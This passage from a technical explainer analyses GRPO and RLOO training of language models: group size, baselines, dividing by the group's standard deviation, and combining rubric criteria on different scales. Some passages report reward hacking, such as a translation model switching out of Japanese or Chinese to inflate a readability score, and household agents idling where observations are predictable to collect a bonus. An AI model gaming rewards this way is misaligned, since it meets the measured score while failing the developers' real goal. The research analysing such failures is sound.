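$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient varies from prompt to prompt, and only sampling more prompts reduces its effect. $c_2$ measures the noise that sampling responses would cause even if the algorithm knew the expected reward exactly, and $c_3$ measures the extra noise from estimating the expected reward using the other responses.

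The $c_3$ term shrinks roughly with the square of the group size, so a modest group is nearly as good as a perfect value model for the prompt. Gong and colleagues measured $c_3$ at 0.91 to 1.01 times $c_2$. At that ratio, estimating the baseline doubles the sampling noise when $G = 2$ but adds about 14% when $G = 8$ and 2% when $G = 64$.

Zhou and colleagues checked this on 500 arithmetic questions with three versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, comparing no baseline, the leave-one-out baseline and the true expected reward. Using no baseline gave the largest error in every case. With eight responses, the leave-one-out error was already close to that of the true expected reward, and with 32 or 64 the two were almost indistinguishable.

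### The best group size for a fixed budget

Generating responses is usually the most expensive part of training. If a developer can afford $N = BG$ responses per step, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Replacing $B$ with $N/G$ turns the error into

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}\right)$$

Increasing $G$ raises the $c_1$ term and lowers the $c_3$ term. Setting the derivative to zero gives the group size with the smallest error:

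$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

The best group size does not depend on the budget $N$, so a developer who can generate twice as many responses should use twice as many prompts and keep the group size the same.

Gong and colleagues estimated the constants partway through training on three synthetic tasks and two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K and DAPO-Math-17k. The table shows the formula's results for these estimates. The last three columns show how far the error exceeds its minimum for a fixed total number of responses.

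| Training task | $c_3/c_1$ | Best $G$ | $G=2$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7.0 | 4 | +19% | +73% | +418% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28.2 | 6 | +47% | +16% | +133% |
| Prime factorisation | 40.9 | 7 | +49% | +8% | +87% |
| GSM8K | 290.9 | 18 | +73% | under 1% | +10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507.3 | 24 | +78% | +1% | +4% |

No single group size suits every task. A group of two gives a smaller error than a group of 16 on base conversion, but an error about 1.7 times as large on GSM8K. On both collections of mathematics problems, any size from 16 to 64 gives an error within 10% of the minimum, so the choice within that range matters little. The best size also changes during training, and Gong and colleagues found that an estimate of it made at the start tended to be too large for later steps.

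A more accurate gradient does not guarantee a better model, and the evidence on final accuracy is weaker. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with 1,024 responses per step and group sizes from 4 to 128, repeating each run five times. Groups of 32 did best from step 300, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. On MATH, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once per setting. With 1,024 responses per step, accuracy was 78.2% for groups of 64, 74.9% for groups of 8 and 76.8% for groups of 4. According to the formula, error rises steadily on either side of a single best size, so the dip at 8 is probably due to chance. If so, the larger groups' lead could be due to chance too.

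Gong and colleagues also tested a method that re-estimates $c_1$ and $c_3$ every 50 steps, with one extra estimate at step 25, and adjusts the group size to match. Because $c_1$ is often tiny, a small error in estimating it can make the group size far too large, so the method adds a penalty for uncertainty that favours smaller groups when the estimate is poor. The method increased training time by 7% to 10%.

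In one experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on DAPO problems and its accuracy was averaged over ten mathematics benchmarks. The adaptive method scored 45.1%. Fixed groups scored 40.8% with 4 responses, 43.7% with 8, 44.2% with 16, 41.4% with 32 and 44.5% with 64. The unexplained drop at 32 is several times larger than the adaptive method's lead over groups of 64, so these results don't show which of the two is better. They do suggest that groups of 4 are too small for this task.

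### Can two responses match sixteen?

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that groups in GRPO mainly serve to contrast good responses with bad ones, and that two responses are enough to do this. This challenges the common view that GRPO needs large groups to estimate the baseline accurately.

Their argument covers rewards that are either right or wrong. Let $\hat p$ be the fraction of the group that is correct, and let $\bar s^+$ and $\bar s^-$ be the average directions for the correct and incorrect responses. With the group-mean baseline, and before any division by the standard deviation, the gradient is

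$$\hat g = \hat p\,(1 - \hat p)\,(\bar s^+ - \bar s^-)$$

Two responses from the same model to the same prompt have a lot in common, such as how they restate the problem and lay out the steps. Subtracting one response's gradient direction from the other's removes much of what they share, which reduces noise. Wu and colleagues note that this might not work for a policy trained from scratch, whose responses may have little in common.

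Wu and colleagues used MATH to train two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a third model with 1.5 billion. They also trained the Qwen models on a subset of the DAPO problems. Each run used either 2 or 16 responses per prompt. They tested the trained models on five mathematics benchmarks, sampling 32 answers to each question. The two-response runs generated 150,000 responses instead of 1.2 million and took 21% of the training time of the 16-response runs. Wu and colleagues report that the two-response runs retained 98.1% of the average performance of the 16-response runs.

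That percentage includes the accuracy the models already had before training. Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, accuracy rose by about 17.0 points with 16 responses and 15.9 with two, so training with two gave about 94% of the improvement. Sixteen responses also gave higher average accuracy in 19 of the 25 comparisons, so the gap of about one point is unlikely to be pure chance, but it is small given that two responses require only an eighth of the sampling.

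Much of the remaining gap may come from tied groups. A policy that answers 70% of questions correctly produces a tied pair 58% of the time. When Wu and colleagues resampled to replace the tied pairs and trained for longer on MATH, training with two responses per prompt overtook training with 16 in less time.

Hard questions are another concern, because two attempts may not include a correct answer. If the policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is 10% with two attempts and 56% with 16. Wu and colleagues prove that eight rounds of two attempts are at least as likely to produce a correct answer as a single round of 16, provided that the policy doesn't get worse between rounds. This holds when both methods generate the same total number of responses, but the two-response runs in their main experiment generated far fewer.

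*It Takes Two* is mathematically compatible with the U-statistic result. In the U-statistic formula, a pair with one right and one wrong response is exactly the contrast that Wu and colleagues describe. Two responses make one pair and 16 make 120, but those 120 pairs share responses, so they provide far less information than 120 separate pairs would. The formula gives the accuracy of one update, while Wu and colleagues measured the model after many updates. Errors in successive updates partly cancel, which probably explains why a much noisier gradient reduced the model's accuracy only slightly.

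Other experiments suggest that returns diminish beyond a handful of responses, though the threshold varies. *Search-E1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Cutting the group from five responses to three lowered the score by 0.9 points, while increasing it from five to eight raised the score by only 0.1 points and took 46% more computing time. In *C-GRPO* (2026), by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 86.1% with groups of 8 and 88.5% with groups of 32, averaged over three runs. The reported uncertainties were 0.4 and 0.3 points, so this difference is clearer than most.

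### Different group sizes for different prompts

A fixed group size gives some prompts too many responses and others too few. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example with groups of eight, in which a hard question gets no correct response and so contributes nothing to training, while an easy one gets more responses than it needs.

Several methods from 2026 vary the number of responses per prompt. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) draws eight responses to every prompt and then distributes the remaining responses unevenly across prompts, keeping the total the same as with groups of 32. *C-GRPO* reports the largest reduction in responses. Its adaptive method averaged 5.8 per prompt and scored 88.9%, about the same as fixed groups of 32.

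Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. The U-statistic formula requires only that the reward be bounded, so it also applies to rubrics. Random errors by a judge add noise to the rewards within a group, which increases $c_3$ but not $c_1$ and so favours larger groups. Rubrics also produce fewer ties, so small groups are less wasteful. The judge has to assess every additional response on every criterion, so enlarging a group takes more work with a rubric than with a program that checks one answer.

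## What dividing by the group's standard deviation does

RLOO subtracts a baseline from each reward, while GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the reward is pass or fail, this division changes the training objective, and researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake.

### The GRPO objective

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a version of PPO without a value model. The advantage of response $i$ is

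$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

and the algorithm maximises the average, over prompts and groups, of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{m_{i,t} - \beta\, k_{i,t}}{|y_i|}$$

The sums run over the responses in the group and the tokens in each response. Here $m_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for token $t$, computed from that token's probability ratio and the advantage $A_i$, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $k_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model. PPO systems for language models usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps it as a separate term, so it does not enter the advantage.

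The original GRPO run used 64 responses per prompt, $\beta = 0.04$ and one update per batch. With one update, every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. Leaving out the KL term, the gradient for one prompt is then

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma\,|y_i|}\, s_i$$

where $s_i$ is again the direction that makes response $i$ more probable. Without the two divisions, this would be the RLOO gradient up to a constant factor. Dividing by $|y_i|$ changes how much one response counts relative to another. Dividing by $\sigma$ changes how much one prompt counts relative to another.

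### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO divides each response's advantage by the number of tokens in the response, so it discourages long incorrect responses less than short ones. If two incorrect responses each have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token response and −0.001 in a 1,000-token response. Among correct responses, the same division favours short ones.

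Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called this a length bias. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had produced longer and longer responses during training, which many researchers took as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argued that the length bias could explain some of the growth. They also found that five open-source implementations of PPO divide by response length, although PPO's objective doesn't.

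Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by $\sigma$ and replaces $|y_i|$ with a constant. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with each method. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect responses on the test benchmarks substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. The experiment removed both divisions at once, but dividing by length is the more likely cause of the longer responses. $\sigma$ is the same for every response in a group, so dividing by it can't favour long responses over short ones.

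Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, fixed the problem differently. Their method, also called DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight. They had noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO barely penalised. The change raised their model's score on AIME, a US mathematics competition, only from 41 to 42, but they report that it made training more stable.

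### How the goal changes

Now set length aside and suppose that the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p$ and the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient at $\nabla_\theta p$. In a large group, $\sigma$ is close to its true value, so dividing by it gives

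$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes what training maximises from the average pass rate across prompts to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is a prompt's pass rate. This follows from the chain rule, since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the factor that the division introduces. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) both derive this result.

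The same improvement counts for more under the new goal when the pass rate is near 0 or 1. Raising a pass rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds 0.10. Statisticians have long used this function to make proportions about equally noisy. An observed pass rate varies most when the true rate is near 50%, but after the transformation its variance is roughly $1/G$ unless the true rate is very close to 0 or 1.

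The effect is weaker in small groups. The table shows the weight on a small improvement in $p$, first for a very large group and then for a group of eight, using Davis and Recht's exact formula. Without the division, the weight is the same for every prompt.

| Pass rate | Weight, very large group | Weight, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 20% or 80% | 2.50 | 2.11 |
| 5% or 95% | 4.59 | 2.47 |
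| 1% or 99% | 10.05 | 2.61 |

In a very large group, an improvement at a 5% pass rate counts 2.3 times as much as one at a 50% pass rate, but in a group of eight it counts only 1.3 times as much. The difference is smaller because most groups of eight contain no correct response at a 5% pass rate and therefore contribute nothing.

Hard prompts don't dominate training even with the extra weight, because a change in the parameters usually moves a very low pass rate less than a moderate one. In the one-parameter policy from the warfarin example, $\nabla_\theta p = p(1-p)$. The expected update is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$ without the division and, in a large group, to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. A prompt with a 5% pass rate gets 19% as large an update as one with a 50% pass rate without the division, and 44% as large with it.

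Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated the effect on a training set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. By the large-group formulas, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% supply 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, they supplied 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

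### A bias or a different goal?

Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a "question-level difficulty bias". They argue that training should maximise expected reward, whose gradient contains no $\sigma$. Bay and Yearick accept the mathematics but describe the division as a modelling choice. In their view, GRPO optimises a different, coherent objective that gives more weight to hard prompts. The disagreement is therefore over whether the average pass rate is the right thing to maximise.

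Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer a transformed goal to the plain pass rate, but they don't think any one goal is best for every task. For a single prompt, every increasing function of $p$ is highest when $p$ is highest. A policy flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would therefore maximise all these goals at once. They compare choosing a goal to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, which often lead to similar classifiers. But real policies can't answer every prompt correctly, so the weights affect which prompts improve and how soon.

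A drawback of the arcsine goal is that it gives a prompt with a 95% pass rate as much extra weight as one with a 5% pass rate. A developer who wants to emphasise only hard prompts can multiply GRPO's advantages by $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of the group that is correct. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, in large groups, this maximises $\arcsin\sqrt p + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weight on an improvement in pass rate is then about 4.4 at a 5% pass rate, 1 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%.

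*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the division is useful regardless of which prompts matter most, because it sets a suitable step size for each one. When the pass rate is near 0 or 1, the objective for that prompt curves less, so the algorithm can safely take a larger step relative to the gradient. Under the paper's assumptions, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than the same update without the division if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. The standard deviation for a prompt is 0.4 when its pass rate is 20% or 80%, so most datasets with a wide range of difficulty should meet this condition. The proof assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct response and that learning on one prompt doesn't affect another, which is only roughly true of language models.

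### Does the division help in practice?

Experiments with pass-or-fail rewards have produced conflicting results on whether the division helps. Ge and colleagues found that it helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, but they found no statistically significant difference at 7 billion parameters. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 60% accuracy with the division and 85% without it, while a 3-billion-parameter model scored 86% with it and 84% without it.

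In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dividing by the standard deviation improved results on hard prompts. They gave each of 6,000 prompts its own one-parameter policy and trained for 150 steps. The quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average pass rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Because each prompt has its own policy, learning to solve one can't help or harm another, so the simulation leaves out the competition between prompts that makes the choice of goal matter.

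Any lead GRPO has in these comparisons could come partly from larger steps. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that removing the division shrinks the advantages by nearly a factor of three when one response in a group of eight is correct. Common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a uniform change in gradient size, but plain gradient ascent does not.

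Dividing by the standard deviation has a limited effect when groups are small and rewards are pass-or-fail. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that in a group of at most 16 responses, some correct and some incorrect, the standard deviation is at least 0.24. It can't exceed 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two such groups by at most a factor of about two.

Rubric rewards have no such limit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After the division, both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although the rewards are ten times as far apart in the first group. If the small differences came from a judge's errors, the policy would learn from those errors as strongly as from real differences. In a group of only two responses, the advantages are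 always 1 and −1 unless the rewards tie, however small the difference between them.

In a test with such graded rewards, the model improved faster and reached higher peak rewards when a fixed multiplier of 6 replaced the division. The two methods give equal advantages when $\sigma$ is about 0.17, so the fixed multiplier produces smaller updates than the division does for groups with a smaller $\sigma$. This is one diagnostic experiment, but its reasoning is sound, and it suggests that the division is riskier with rubrics than with pass-or-fail checks.

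### Dropping groups with no variation

When every response in a group gets the same reward, $\sigma$ is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. To avoid dividing by zero, most implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator or skip the prompt. Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of the prompts in their dataset would produce one with eight responses, and 17% would still do so with 64.

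As the policy improves, it answers more prompts correctly every time, so fewer prompts in each batch affect the update. The gradient becomes smaller and noisier even though the batch size hasn't changed. DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards all-correct and all-incorrect groups and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with batches of 512 prompts and 16 responses to each. They added their techniques one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and produced the largest gain, raising the AIME score from 42 to 50. It required more responses per update but fewer updates, so total training time changed little.

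GRPO learns nothing from the groups this filter discards, so if their replacements come from the same pool of prompts, the filter makes the expected update larger without changing its direction. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter discards hard prompts and tilts training towards those of medium difficulty, but hard prompts would contribute little to the update even without it. *Reinforce-Ada* samples more responses to hard prompts, which changes how much the policy learns from them.

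Dynamic sampling doesn't always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. The paper's explanation is that filtering can remove the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. But DAPO, as Yu and colleagues describe it, removes whole groups. Larger effective updates late in training are a more plausible cause.

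### Biased advantages in the groups that remain

The average reward of a group is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate, but only when one counts every group. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, studied the mixed groups alone, before any division by $\sigma$. The average of the baseline $\hat p$ in these groups is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

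This is higher than $p$ when $p$ is below one half and lower when $p$ is above it. On average, mixed groups therefore underestimate advantages on hard prompts and overestimate them on easy ones. The error is zero at $p = 0.5$, and for any other fixed pass rate it shrinks quickly as the group grows.

Suppose the policy has a 10% chance of answering a prompt correctly and $G = 4$. With a perfect baseline of 0.1, a correct response would have an advantage of 0.9 and an incorrect one −0.1.

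| Correct responses | Chance | Share of mixed groups | Baseline | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 29.2% | 84.8% | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 14.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.01% | – | 1 | 0 | – |

A mixed group contains at least one correct response, so its baseline is at least 0.25. On average it is 0.29, almost three times the true pass rate. Every advantage in a mixed group is therefore too low. Yang and colleagues prove that this always happens when $p$ is below $1/G$. With a 90% pass rate, the baseline averages 0.71 instead of 0.9, so the advantages are too high.

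In the mixed groups of this example, a correct response has an average advantage of 0.68 instead of 0.9. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from the group-mean baseline, which shrinks the expected gradient by a quarter on every prompt when $G = 4$. With RLOO, which avoids this shrinkage, the average is 0.90. Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO gives too little weight to correct responses on hard prompts, but the baseline's effect is the same on easy prompts.

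The remaining error is on incorrect responses, whose RLOO advantage averages −0.37 in mixed groups instead of −0.1. Incorrect responses in all-incorrect groups get an advantage of zero, which brings the average over all groups to exactly −0.1. The theorem is correct about mixed groups, but it doesn't show that the expected gradient points in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues also state that the baseline is unbiased over all groups.

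Dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't remove the error. With the true mean and standard deviation, a correct response in this example would have a standardised advantage of 3.0. In mixed groups of four, GRPO gives it 1.52 on average.

### The proposed correction

Yang and colleagues propose History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), which keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's accuracy across recent batches. If a group's pass rate $\hat p$ is below $C$, the method treats the prompt as hard. It multiplies the advantages of correct responses by $\lambda e^{|\hat p - C|}$ and those of incorrect responses by $\lambda e^{-|\hat p - C|}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant the developer sets. On easy prompts it swaps the two factors.

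If $C = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$ and one response in four is correct, the advantages in the example change from 0.75 and −0.25 to 0.96 and −0.19. Both are closer to the true values of 0.9 and −0.1. If two of the four are correct, $\hat p$ equals $C$ and the method leaves the advantages unchanged, even though the baseline is further from 0.1 than when one is correct.

Yang and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems using GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio per response. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks before and after adding the correction.

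| Model | GRPO | GSPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.5% → 48.7% | 47.1% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6% → 52.5% | 50.2% → 51.7% | 50.7% → 53.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.7% → 27.1% | 24.9% → 25.8% | 26.5% → 28.1% |

The average improved in all nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.9 points, and scores on two programming benchmarks also rose. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and GRPO, accuracy rose by 3.4 points on the hardest MATH problems and stayed about the same on easier ones.

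The gains are consistent, but correcting the bias may not have caused them. HA-DW gives more weight to rare successes on hard prompts, which could help even if the original advantages were accurate. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed value of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 46.5% to about 48%, so most of the benefit came from the reweighting, not from tracking the policy's history. A comparison with RLOO would help separate the two explanations, because RLOO removes most of the shortfall on correct responses without giving hard prompts extra weight.

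## Criteria measured on different scales

With several criteria, GRPO adds up each response's weighted scores and then standardises the total. The developer's weights match each criterion's relative influence only if the scores vary by similar amounts. Suppose a group of translations scores between 0.64 and 0.70 for accuracy and between 0.4 and 0.9 for readability. With equal weights, their ranking by total score depends almost entirely on readability.

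Write $c_{ik}$ for the score of response $i$ on criterion $k$, and $\bar c_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for the group's mean and standard deviation on that criterion. The standardised score is $z_{ik} = (c_{ik} - \bar c_k)/\sigma_k$, and the total reward differs from its group mean by

$$r_i - \bar r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\sigma_k\, z_{ik}$$

Adding raw scores weights each standardised criterion by its standard deviation, as *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out. A criterion that varies five times as much as another therefore counts five times as much.

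Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express the imbalance as a correlation. Their Theorem 1 covers large groups and equal weights. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total, the GRPO advantage $A$ correlates with criterion $k$ by

$$\text{Corr}(c_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j\neq k}\text{Cov}(c_k, c_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_k}$$

If the criteria are independent, their covariances are zero, and the advantage's correlation with criterion $k$ is $\sigma_k/\sigma$. For two criteria with standard deviations of 1 and 5, $\sigma = \sqrt{26} \approx 5.10$, so the advantage correlates 0.20 with the first criterion and 0.98 with the second. The first accounts for only 4% of the variance in the advantage.

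The imbalance is worse when the criteria conflict. If these two have a correlation of −0.5, the advantage's correlation with the first criterion is −0.33, so the update tends to make responses that score lower on that criterion more likely.

Dropping GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, doesn't help when criteria are measured on different scales. The division rescales every advantage in the group by the same factor, so it can't change how strongly the advantages correlate with each criterion.

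### Standardising each criterion first

MO-GRPO standardises each criterion within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \frac{c_{ik} - \bar c_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Ichihara and colleagues set every weight to 1 and leave other weights to future work. *GDPO* (2026) uses the same step. With equal weights and $K$ uncorrelated criteria, the advantage has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with each criterion, or 0.71 when $K = 2$. For the conflicting pair above, both correlations are 0.50.

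The formula also makes the units irrelevant. Multiplying a criterion's scores by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant multiplies both $c_{ik} - \bar c_k$ and $\sigma_k$ by $a$, so $a$ cancels. Under GRPO, a change of units can reverse a ranking. For example, a translation that scores 0.70 for accuracy and 0.50 for readability ranks above one that scores 0.60 and 0.55, because the totals are 1.20 and 1.15. If readability runs from 0 to 100 instead, the totals become 50.7 and 55.6, and the second translation ranks higher.

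With three or more criteria, standardising doesn't guarantee equal influence. Suppose brevity has a correlation of −0.6 with both correctness and completeness, which have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.75 with both correctness and completeness but −0.15 with brevity, because brevity's negative correlations with the other two criteria outweigh its own contribution to the advantage.

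Standardising each criterion separately also keeps a small weight small when the other criteria tie. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, used GRPO to train agents on simulated household tasks, with a small bonus for predicting what the agent would observe next. When every attempt in a group fails, the reward is a constant plus $\lambda s_i$, where $\lambda$ is the bonus's weight and $s_i$ its unweighted size. Only the bonus varies, so dividing the total reward by its standard deviation cancels $\lambda$. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and all three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less. The agents had learned to stay where observations were easy to predict. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of training without the bonus.

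In the MO-GRPO formula, a weight of 0.1 would still multiply the standardised bonus by 0.1. This protection disappears if the algorithm standardises the sum again within each group.

### The bandit and translation experiments

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. The policy sampled eight at a time from 50 options. Three reward functions ranked the options identically on average but added noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second function also subtracted a tenth of the first function's reward, so the two conflicted. Over five random seeds, GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three and found a better policy sooner.

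They then trained three language models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to translate English into Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was an automatic readability score. For the Llama model, readability scores on the test set had a standard deviation two to three and a half times that of BLEURT, depending on the type of text. If readability's standard deviation within a group is three times BLEURT's and the two scores are independent, GRPO's advantage has a correlation of 0.95 with readability and 0.32 with BLEURT.

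GRPO raised the Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in a language other than Japanese. In one example, it paraphrased the English sentence in simpler English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. MO-GRPO's Japanese version of the same sentence scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

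GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared each trained model's translations with the original model's. The table gives the trained models' win rates, including those for English–Chinese, where a different readability measure varied more than ten times as much as BLEURT.

| Task and base model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
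| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |
| Chinese, Llama, with a penalty for other languages | 71.5% | 69.6% | 74.0% |

MO-GRPO won every comparison, but the last two rows suggest that much of its lead came from a faulty reward, which a model could increase by writing in a language other than Chinese. With this reward, 69% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO, because standardising reduced the gain from switching languages. Adding a large penalty for writing in another language cut these figures to 1.2% and 0.6%, and GRPO's win rate rose to within 2.5 points of MO-GRPO's.

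The win rates need to be interpreted with some caution. MO-GRPO left the Qwen model's two Japanese scores almost unchanged, at 0.67 each, yet GPT-4o-mini chose its translations 88.8% of the time. Either the model improved in ways that neither reward measured, or the judge's choices depended on something other than accuracy and readability.

The severity of the problem also depends on the model. When Ichihara and colleagues repeated the Japanese experiment with larger models, GRPO made the output of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model more readable without lowering its BLEURT score. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, BLEURT fell slightly under GRPO, from 0.59 to 0.57, and rose to 0.62 under MO-GRPO.

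Giving rewards equal influence can also stall training. In a test on general instructions, one reward came from a reward model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other was higher for answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the Llama model's reward-model score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when both rewards matter, but a developer who wanted better answers of about the same length would have gained almost nothing.

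In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of standardising rewards before or after adding them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. One reward measured how many of the seven responses in a group agreed on the final answer, and the other measured the model's confidence in its own tokens. When they added the rewards first, the gradient from the confidence reward was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from agreement, and accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 69.4% before falling to 46.5% by step 280. When they standardised first, accuracy peaked at 73.0% and was 67.2% at step 280. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap at step 280 is large.

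### How the effective weights shift

Dividing each criterion's score by its own standard deviation $\sigma_k$ changes the weight on criterion $k$'s raw score from $w_k$ to $w_k/\sigma_k$, which depends on how the responses in the group scored. This can change the order of the responses, whereas GRPO's division of the total by one standard deviation only changes how much the prompt counts.

For the warfarin question, the weights are 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for brevity. Suppose that, of 16 responses, eight are correct, eight are complete and 15 are short enough.

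| Criterion | Set weight | Responses that meet it | Standard deviation | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 15 of 16 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

Brevity now outweighs completeness, the reverse of what the developer's weights imply. A correct, complete answer of more than 40 words gets a lower advantage than a correct, short one that omits the alternative painkiller and the warning signs. If eight of the 16 responses had stayed within 40 words, the original order would have held.

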